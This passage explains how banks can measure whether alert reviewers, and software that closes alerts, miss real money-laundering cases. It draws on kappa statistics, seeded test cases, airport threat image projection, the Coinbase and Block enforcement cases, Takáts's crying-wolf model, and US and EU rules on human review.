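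Two competent people can disagree about an alert, and a bank that treats the checker as always right will mistake some disagreements for errors. It can measure the problem by giving the same alerts to several checkers and calculating Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two checkers each escalate 4% of alerts and agree on 96% of all alerts, each closes half of the alerts that the other escalates. Their overall agreement is high mostly because both close nearly everything. Two people who each escalated a random 4% would agree on about 92%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only 0.48.

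Breast screening offers the best evidence on second opinions, since two readers normally examine each woman's mammograms in Britain. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covered 81 pairs of readers and 83,265 examinations in Scotland. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Pairs who agreed more often didn't find significantly more or fewer cancers, so high agreement doesn't prove accuracy. A modest relationship could have gone undetected, because some pairs had read few examinations.

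In Scotland, the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was more experienced, and less when the second reader was. De Vries and colleagues conclude that junior readers relied on their seniors, although the records don't show which second readers looked.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used better information, from the screening of 1.1 million women in England. The computer system hid the first reader's decision from the second reader in about a third of cases. The figures below are for women attending for the first time.

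| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls the woman, first decision hidden | Second reader recalls the woman, first decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for more tests | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Seeing that the first reader had recalled a woman made second readers more likely to recall her too, but seeing an all-clear made no measurable difference. Each screening centre mostly either hid first readers' decisions or showed them, and first readers also behaved slightly differently at centres that hid decisions, so other differences between centres may explain some of the difference in recalls. The cancer detection rate was about the same whether decisions were hidden or shown. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers when second readers worked blind and 76% when they could see the first reader's decision, though blind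 reading led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

The English result is mildly reassuring for banks, because anyone who checks closed alerts is always reviewing cases that someone else has already cleared. But the mammogram reader sees only a colleague's verdict, while the bank's checker may also read a persuasive argument for closing the alert. The bank can easily hide that argument until the checker has recorded a decision. To hide the first reviewer's decision as well, the bank has to include some escalated alerts in the sample, because a checker who receives only closed alerts can infer what the first reviewer decided.

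Checkers get tired too, and violations are even rarer in their work than in level 1 review, which makes the low-prevalence effect more likely. About 4% of the invented bank's alerts are true, but only around 1% of its closed alerts are. If checkers recognise 70% of the violations that reviewers missed, the bank's estimate of its misses will be 30% too low. The estimate will be lower still if checkers tend to miss the same violations as reviewers, for example because both have learned to expect cafés to take cash. To find out how much to correct the estimate, the bank could add a few known missed violations to the checkers' sample and see how many they recognise.

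### What a clean sample proves

If a checker examines 300 randomly chosen closures and finds no missed violations, the true rate of missed violations could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. When a share *p* of all closures are missed violations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this 3 ÷ *n* limit the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened.

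The OCC's handbook uses the same reasoning. An examiner chooses a confidence level and the highest tolerable error rate, and these determine the smallest error-free sample that can support the conclusion that the true rate is below that maximum. For 95% confidence and a maximum of 1%, that is 299 items. If the sample contains errors, the upper limit on the true rate rises. One missed violation in 300 closures is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%, and three with up to 2.6%.

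At the invented bank, an error rate of 1% means about 100 missed violations a month, a quarter of all the true alerts. A clean sample of 300 therefore can't rule out a reviewer hit rate as low as 75%. The error rate looks low because it includes the false alerts, which almost any reviewer would close correctly.

They also make it hard to notice when reviewers get worse.

| | Hit rate 90% | Hit rate 70% |
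|---|---|---|
| Violations missed per month | 40 | 120 |
| Share of all closures | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Expected misses in a random sample of 300 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Expected catches among 50 seeded cases | 45 | 35 |

Suppose the bank investigates whenever the sample contains four or more missed violations. With reviewers at 90%, it would investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. With reviewers at 70%, it would fail to investigate about half the time, even if the checkers never made a mistake. To detect the fall reliably by comparing random samples from two months, the bank would have to check about 2,000 closures in each. At 30 minutes a closure, that would take 1,000 hours a month, over 40% of the time it has for reviewing alerts initially.

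### Planting known cases

The last row of the table shows a method that takes less reviewer time. It uses seeded cases, which are known true cases that the bank places in the review queue without telling the reviewer. Suppose the bank plants 50 a month and investigates whenever reviewers catch 40 or fewer. If reviewers still catch 90% of true cases on average, the bank will investigate needlessly in 2% to 3% of months. If their catch rate falls to 70%, the bank has a 96% chance of noticing in any given month. At 14 minutes each, the 50 seeded cases take reviewers less than 12 hours, compared with 150 hours for checking 300 closures.

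The difference arises because every seeded case tests the hit rate, while nearly every item in a random sample involves an innocent customer and so provides no information about it.

Seeding also helps explain why reviewers are missing more. The bank already knows how often they escalate ordinary alerts, nearly all of which are false. If reviewers catch 70% of seeded cases and escalate about 7% of false alerts, they resemble the stricter team in the earlier signal detection example, which could still tell true alerts from false ones. If they escalate 31% of false alerts instead, they resemble the less able team. The bank has to look at both rates because a reviewer who escalated everything would get a perfect score on the seeded cases alone.

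To make a convincing seed, the bank can take an old case that led to a suspicious activity report, change the names, dates and amounts, and give the invented customer a believable history. A reviewer who looks up the customer's business and finds that it doesn't exist will soon suspect a test. The bank also has to stop an escalated seed before anyone files a report about a fictional person.

As in a silent trial, the old cases include only violations that somebody recognised, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the seeds than of the violations in real alerts. A bank can reduce this bias by including violations that reviewers first closed and checkers later caught. It can also rely more on changes in the catch rate than on its level, provided the seeds stay equally difficult.

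### Fake weapons at airports

Airports have used seeding for decades under the name threat image projection (TIP). The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of some real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. European rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

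Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether those scores are meaningful. They analysed 1.2 million fake items that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. For each half-year, they split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. From this they calculated reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck.

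A reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison of groups, required 93 fake items per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. More were needed later because most screeners were catching nearly all the fake items, so their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. In the last half-year, 0.9 would have required 728 items, more than any screener saw. The invented bank's 50 seeds a month come to two or three per reviewer, so collecting 100 results on each would take more than three years. The bank can use the seeds to measure the team, but individual results would be too unreliable to set bonuses fairly.

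The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores found more of these items, but on average screeners found only 79%, less than their TIP scores would suggest. One reason may be that some of the fake images are too easy to spot. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated a sample of the images and, according to Buser and colleagues, judged about a third unrealistic. An earlier study compared TIP scores with covert tests in two sets of data and found a relationship in only one.

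Buser and colleagues want airports to keep the covert tests. TIP tests only how well screeners read images, and a screener who learns that a suspicious item isn't a fake may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A bank's nearest equivalent to a covert test would be to send an invented customer's payments through the monitor, which would test both the monitor's recall and the reviewer.

It is harder to establish whether seeding also keeps people attentive. The best evidence comes from four laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in which students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. In one, the researchers mixed 50 extra searches into 250 ordinary ones. Each extra search contained a target, which the program pointed out afterwards. With these extra searches, students found more of the targets in the ordinary ones without raising more false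 alarms, though the task was so easy that they hardly ever raised any.

The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When students searched for Ts and Os but only Ts were planted, they found more Ts but no more Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain why, since people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. In the final experiment, detection of that letter rose from 71% to 79%. Students who got feedback did better overall, but planted targets helped even without it, so they seem to work mainly by making targets feel less rare.

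The paper also cites field research in which airports with TIP detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners called the work more engaging. This is weak evidence, because airports that adopt TIP may differ in other ways, and the performance data are mostly secret.

A bank planting 50 cases a month shouldn't expect much of this benefit. In the experiment, 50 planted targets raised the share of searches containing a target from 10% to 25%. At the invented bank, 50 planted cases would raise the share of true alerts in the queue from 3.8% to 4.3%, which reviewers would hardly notice. Doubling the original share would take about 430 planted cases, all of which the bank would have to write, and about 100 hours of review time. If most of them were structuring cases, reviewers might get better at spotting structuring but not anything else. Small-scale planting is therefore mainly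 a way to measure reviewers' attention, with feedback as a useful extra.

### Coinbase's backlog

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase found out what its reviewers had been doing only by sampling their work, according to the January 2023 *Consent Order* that settled the New York State Department of Financial Services' case against the company.

During the pandemic, Coinbase grew to 15 times as many new customer sign-ups in May 2021 as in January 2020, and 25 times as many transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020. The company had too few staff to keep up with its alerts, and until that November its case management system was inadequate. By the end of 2021 more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old.

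Coinbase told the regulator that it would clear the backlog by the end of February 2022, and hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" it. The training it offered in January and February didn't suit a workforce of that size, and Coinbase kept poor attendance records. The contracting firms were supposed to check their own people's work, but the firms didn't always meet Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing their checks.

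By March, Coinbase's own quality reviews had found serious problems with some of the contracting firms. In April, Coinbase told the regulator that it had resolved the backlog. In May, it hired an audit firm to check the work of three contracting firms that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. In July, the auditors reported, based on sampling, that more than half of those alerts failed the check. At one firm, 96% of 186 sampled alerts of one kind failed. At another, 73% of the sampled alerts of one kind failed.

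Coinbase decided to re-review the roughly 11,000 alerts from the firm with the 96% failure rate, and in August added about 41,000 from the firm with the 73% rate. It told the New York State Department of Financial Services about the problem only in July, although it had been under a formal agreement with the department since February. The department later identified cases of possible money laundering, suspected child abuse material and potential drug trafficking that Coinbase had failed to catch promptly because of the backlog. Coinbase filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after it first learned of the activity, although the limit is 30 days. It agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance.

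The auditors checked a sample of alerts, and the order doesn't explain how they chose it. People sometimes overstate the findings; White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million Settlement* (2023), for example, reads as if somebody had checked all 73,000 alerts and over half had failed. The 96% is precise for the kind of alert the auditors sampled, since a random sample of 186 would put the true rate between about 92% and 98%, but it may not apply to the firm's other alerts. The auditors also examined three firms that Coinbase already suspected, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the contractors.

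The order doesn't define a failed check either. In some of those files, contractors may have made the right decision but explained it poorly, so a 96% failure rate doesn't mean that they missed 96% of the violations.

The case is also not good evidence of alert fatigue. The contractors were new, badly trained, loosely supervised and working to a deadline, and any of these could have produced bad reviews on its own. They had also been at the task for only weeks. Separating the effect of volume would require a similar group with the same training and a smaller queue, and Coinbase had none. The case does show how misleading a count of closed alerts can be, since by that measure the project had succeeded in April.

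### Alerts that software closes

A bank needs to sample alerts closed by software separately from those closed by people, because in a combined sample a low error rate in one group can hide a high rate in the other. The automated triage at Community Federal Savings Bank, described earlier, closed most of the bank's alerts, so a sample of only the reviewers' decisions would have covered very little of what the bank dismissed.

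The statistics of sampling are the same whether a person or a model closes the alerts. If the invented bank lets its model close all 9,076 low-risk alerts, 80 of which flag real violations, a random sample of 300 will contain two or three missed violations on average. But software tends to repeat its mistakes. A tired reviewer may miss one structuring case and catch the next, while a model that misreads a transaction code will misread it every time. When a checker finds one wrong closure, the bank should search for every other closure with the same feature. It should also draw a new sample whenever the model, its instructions or its data feed changes.

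Seeding is even easier with software, because a bank can run thousands of old cases through it overnight. Berkovic adds that a bank can give an AI agent nearly identical cases to see whether it decides them the same way, which is impractical with people. Neither test reveals much about new kinds of crime, so the bank still needs people to examine a random sample of the alerts the software closes, without seeing its reasons.

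Where the software only recommends closure and a person approves it, Berkovic suggests watching how often the person disagrees. Frequent disagreement may mean that the model is poor. If the person almost never disagrees, it may be because nobody is checking or because the model is very good. A few seeds with wrong recommendations would show which.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US banking agencies issued jointly in April, replaced an earlier statement about models for anti-money-laundering work. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents (OCC, 2026), so a bank that lets an AI agent close alerts will depend heavily on its own sampling to show that the closures are sound.

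### Changing thresholds and workloads

The OCC's handbook tells examiners to look for the root cause of errors, because errors that look isolated may share a cause. In alert review, the pattern of misses can show which of the causes described earlier is responsible, such as lost trust in one rule or too little time per alert. A reviewer who misses far more seeds than others over a long period probably needs training.

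For a decision about the threshold, the bank has to turn its results into a hit rate:

reviewer hit rate = true alerts escalated ÷ (true alerts escalated + estimated true alerts closed)

Suppose reviewers at the invented bank escalate 280 true alerts a month, and checkers find four missed violations in a random sample of 300 closures. The best estimate is that reviewers missed about 135 violations, for a hit rate of 67%. But with a sample this small, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 37 to 345, and the hit rate anywhere from 45% to 88%. If checkers have found 21 missed violations in 1,800 sampled closures after six months, the range for the hit rate narrows to between 61% and 79%.

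That is enough to act on. In the earlier comparison of thresholds, the looser setting was worth keeping only if reviewers recognised more than about 79% of true alerts, assuming they would recognise 90% at the stricter one. The bank could therefore move to the stricter threshold and then check whether the extra time for each alert has helped. If reviewers recognise 80% or fewer of the 350 true alerts that remain, the bank will catch no more violations than before, and it should restore the old threshold and look for another cause.

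The bank could use seeds to test more quickly whether a shorter queue helps. Before shortening the queue for everyone, it could shorten it for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers for a few weeks and plant the same cases in both groups' queues. With about 60 seeds in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference between catching 70% of them and catching 90%. It would need somewhat more seeds if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. If both groups catch about the same share, a shorter queue is unlikely to solve the problem, and the bank can spend the money on training or better records.

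Checking also takes review time. If the 150 hours a month needed to check 300 closures come out of the reviewers' 2,400, the time left for each alert falls from 14 minutes to 13. A bank with overworked reviewers may do better to start with seeds and a small random sample, and to hire separate checkers before expanding either.

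## Liability, staffing and the rules on human review

A bank could plant known cases among its alerts, recheck a sample of closed alerts and test activity below its alert thresholds for a small part of what it spends on reviewing alerts. Many banks still run monitors that produce too many false alerts and never measure their reviewers' hit rate, partly because the law punishes some mistakes much more heavily than others.

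### Why banks alert too much

If a bank misses money launderers, a regulator may fine it years later. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster. A false alert only takes up a reviewer's time. The UBS penalty would pay for roughly three million reviews at €35 each, the price assumed in the payment-monitoring design described earlier.

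A bank compliance officer who raises an alert threshold has to defend that choice if a launderer later turns up below it, but nobody has to answer for the false alerts that a low threshold produces. An officer without a risk analysis to justify a higher threshold is therefore safest choosing the setting that raises the most alerts. At Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, software raised alerts on Bitcoin transfers only when the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected to terrorism. In 2025, the New York State Department of Financial Services objected that Block had set this threshold above zero without a risk analysis to support it.

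Staff costs, however, give banks a reason to limit alerts, as U.S. Bank did when it capped them to fit its headcount. A bank that fears penalties but keeps a tight budget may therefore raise too many alerts and review each one too quickly.

Fear of penalties can also lead banks to file SARs mainly to protect themselves, which compliance staff call defensive filing. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, an article by the law firm Adams and Reese, attributes the habit chiefly to fear of criticism from examiners. American Banker's opinion piece *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* describes how repeated reports on the same customer came to serve as a "regulatory shield" for banks that kept the customer. US institutions filed more than 4.1 million SARs in 2025, a record and about 8% more than in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit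 Record in 2025* (2026). The increase alone doesn't prove that banks are filing defensively, since more fraud would also produce more reports.

### The crying-wolf model of reporting

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2006) worked out when this fear makes reports less useful, using a model with one bank, one government and one payment that may be money laundering.

1. The bank can pay to monitor the payment. Monitoring makes the payment look either suspicious or innocent, but the bank can never be certain.
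2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether there is a report, and can't tell how strong the suspicion was.
3. The government decides how much effort to put into investigating reported and unreported payments.
4. If the government prosecutes laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. The bank pays no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

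Takáts also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. A bank can't escape the fine by showing that the payment looked innocent at the time, so it will report even an innocent-looking payment if

fine > cost of a report ÷ (chance that the payment is laundering × chance that the government discovers it unreported)

Suppose 1% of payments are laundering, monitoring gives the right answer 90% of the time, and it costs $5 to monitor a payment and $50 to report one. The government uncovers the truth about 74% of reported payments and 1% of unreported ones. These figures are invented but fit the model's equations. A payment that looks innocent still has about a 0.11% chance of being laundering, so the bank saves money by reporting everything if the fine is higher than $50 ÷ (0.0011 × 0.01), or about $4.5 million.

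| Fine for unreported laundering | What the bank does | Laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|
| Too low to make monitoring worthwhile | Files no reports | 9% |
| About $116,000 to $4.5 million | Reports only suspicious-looking payments | 67% |
| Above $4.5 million | Reports every payment | 9% |

When the bank reports every payment, the reports don't help the government decide which ones to investigate. The government spreads its effort evenly and prosecutes the same 9% as it would with no reports, but somebody has also paid for the monitoring and reporting. In the model, the reports lose their value only because they no longer distinguish suspicious payments from the rest, not because anyone gets tired or stops paying attention.

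Takáts proposes lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder, which already makes an unreported payment riskier for the bank.

In the model, automation could also lead the bank to over-report. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything would fall from $4.5 million to about $450,000. Thomson Reuters likewise expects AI agents to cause a surge in SARs and add noise.

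### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts found that US figures fitted the model. Fines and restitution rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed.

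This is weak evidence for a causal claim. It covers one country for less than a decade, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Prosecutions also peaked before the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that Takáts considers a likely source of excessive fines.

In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly where the inspection led to action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Both high-quality and poor reports increased.

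dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, studied Italy from 2009 to 2012, after it had told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that false reports had probably increased and that bankers were likely to "cry wolf". They also concluded that banks missed less laundering, but they inferred this from their theoretical model because nobody can count missed laundering directly.

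The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In Takáts's model, pressure on banks improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit. Gara and colleagues may have observed banks that were still below it, and a reprimand is a much milder threat than the American penalties. Their study is good evidence that inspections don't have to produce useless reports, but it can't show what happens when fines are very large.

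The model's assumption that investigators cannot tell strong cases from weak ones goes too far for real reports. A SAR includes a written account of the suspicion, so an investigator can judge the case by reading it. But reading takes time. According to Adams and Reese, investigators in the US tax agency's large districts download thousands of SARs a month, and one of the agency's managers said, "If everything is important, then nothing is important." Language models could help the agency sort the reports, but they could also help banks describe weak suspicions as persuasively as strong ones, which would make the model's assumption more realistic.

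### When alerts arrive faster than decisions

If alerts increase and the number of reviewers doesn't, the bank must either spend less time on each alert or let them accumulate. The arithmetic of accumulation is simple:

monthly growth of the backlog = alerts raised − alerts decided

If reviewers take the oldest alerts first, a new alert waits for

backlog ÷ alerts decided per month

The invented bank from the earlier sections decides 10,395 alerts a month at about 14 minutes each. If its alerts rise by 10% and its staff stays the same, after a year 12,474 alerts will be waiting, about 480 of them true, and a new alert will wait 36 days. To clear the backlog in six months while keeping up with new alerts, the bank would have to decide about 13,500 a month. That would require 30% more staff, even though alerts rose by only 10%. Without new staff, reviewers would have less than 11 minutes for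 each alert.

A bank can shorten the wait for serious cases by reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first. But if new high-scoring alerts keep arriving, nobody ever reads the low-scoring ones, and the bank has in effect raised its alert threshold without testing what it will miss.

Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. If that took two years, the company received about 200 more alerts a day than it resolved. The New York State Department of Financial Services found two main causes. Block had failed to predict how Cash App's growth would affect alerts and staffing, and it had introduced new monitoring tools that raised more alerts. A bank can build up a similar backlog if it improves its monitor's recall without hiring more reviewers.

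Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to file a SAR. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block began a case investigation an average of 70 days after the alert and filed the SAR an average of 129 days after the alert. At times, filing took more than a year. Potentially illegal activity could continue during these delays, so even a reviewer who eventually recognised every true alert would have prevented less harm than one who did so sooner.

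Block paid New York $40 million. It also agreed to pay 48 state regulators $80 million over its anti-money-laundering controls, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*. New York's findings on Block's backlog concern delay and include no estimate of how many true alerts its reviewers wrongly closed. A company under this kind of scrutiny has a strong reason to clear its alerts but a weaker reason to check the decisions. Coinbase roughly followed this pattern when it hired contractors to clear its own backlog.

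### What US rules require

New York's Part 504, in force since 2017, has the most specific requirements for monitoring systems. Banks and money transmitters regulated by the state must document their detection rules, thresholds and underlying assumptions, and test the system end to end before and after launch. They must also keep reviewing whether the rules and thresholds are still suitable, and have written procedures for investigating alerts and deciding which lead to a report. The board or a senior officer must certify compliance every year.

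These duties cover much of what the earlier sections recommend for the monitor. For the reviewers, Part 504 requires a procedure and qualified staff, but a bank could meet both requirements without knowing whether its reviewers recognise 90% of true alerts or 50%.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced the general guidance of 2011 and the 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The issuing agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

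In the café owner's case, a simple rule that counts cash deposits probably falls outside the guidance, and so does a language model that recommends closing the alert. A machine-learning score used between those two steps to rank the alert falls inside it. The guidance is not enforceable, however, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

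The largest change is still a proposal. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed to judge anti-money-laundering programmes by their effectiveness instead of "mere technical compliance". Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* says the proposal separates establishing a programme from implementing it. Once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over significant or systemic failures to implement it, and would have to consult FinCEN first.

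The comment period ended on 9 June, and FinCEN had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. According to K2 Integrity, the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, so it could not bind banks before December 2027. International criticism may complicate the rule's adoption. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported on 3 December that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards for fighting money laundering, and two other bodies had found US efforts inadequate.

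In terms of Takáts's model, the proposal would reduce the expected fine for an isolated miss, which should make defensive filing less attractive, but it would not make a useless report more expensive. The proposal would still require independent testing, which would have to focus on effectiveness. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* adds that auditors should not substitute their own subjective judgement for the bank's decisions about how to design its programme. An auditor might therefore hesitate to criticise a threshold, but could still re-review closed alerts, because that tests how well the programme works.

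### What EU rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, and disregard or override that output. Awareness is a modest safeguard, given that the fraud analysts described earlier recognised fake explanations as poor but hardly changed their decisions.

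The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A firm that depends on either date should check whether the amendment is in force.

The date makes little difference for most money-laundering monitoring systems, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include them. The list covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts software used to detect financial fraud. The Act's preamble also says that financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive banks' reports, do not count as law enforcement users when they analyse information under anti-money-laundering law. Surveillance of a firm's own staff could be different, since the list includes AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour. A bank might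 therefore need stricter human oversight when it monitors its traders' messages than when it monitors its customers' payments.

Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, lets banks make decisions by automated means, including AI, under certain conditions. It requires "meaningful human intervention" in any such decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicion.

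Closing an alert is not on that list, so the regulation doesn't explicitly require a person to do it. The regulation mainly protects customers from being wrongly turned away by a machine. A customer whose alert is wrongly closed has no reason to complain, but the error can harm the public. Banks must still monitor customers and report suspicions, so they can't automate closures carelessly.

### Whether a signature means anything

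A bank could meet a requirement for human approval by having a reviewer click "agree" under each recommendation. At 30 seconds a click, approving all 10,395 alerts at the hypothetical bank would take about 87 hours a month. In the same time, a careful investigator could re-review about 170 closed alerts at 30 minutes each, and the bank would learn far more about its errors.

Critics of mandatory approval also object that signing off makes the reviewer responsible for a decision largely shaped by the people who chose the model, the threshold and the number of staff. Investigators at the European bank in Gerlings and Constantiou's study already had to defend decisions influenced by scores they couldn't explain. Management can blame the reviewer if something goes wrong, and customers and regulators may believe that a person examined the evidence when nobody did.

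Defenders of human review reply that somebody has to answer for the decision. A named reviewer can explain months later why they closed an alert, and an auditor can compare that person's decisions with a colleague's. Good records also weaken one cause of defensive filing. In Takáts's model, the bank reports innocent-looking payments partly because it can't prove afterwards that they looked innocent. A real bank has at least some evidence if it records which transactions the reviewer examined and why they made sense.

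US policy has recently moved away from records of decisions not to file suspicious activity reports (SARs). In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators published an FAQ on when banks must file SARs, which states that banks have no obligation to document these decisions. Skipping the notes saves time on obvious false positives, but makes it harder for a bank to audit or defend its decisions to close alerts.

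A signature helps to assign responsibility, as its defenders say, but it is poor evidence that a review took place. A bank can make it better evidence by recording which files the reviewer opened and asking for the provisional decision described earlier. Someone who controls the budget should sign off on staffing and thresholds, as in Part 504's annual certification.

European courts have been willing to treat a decision as automated even when a human formally makes it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. That case concerned people whom a score might harm, so it offers little guidance on alerts that a bank closes in the customer's favour.

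None of the US or EU rules described here requires a bank to measure its reviewers' hit rate or sets a minimum for it. Independent testing could measure the hit rate, and a regulator can order a bank to re-review old alerts after a failure.
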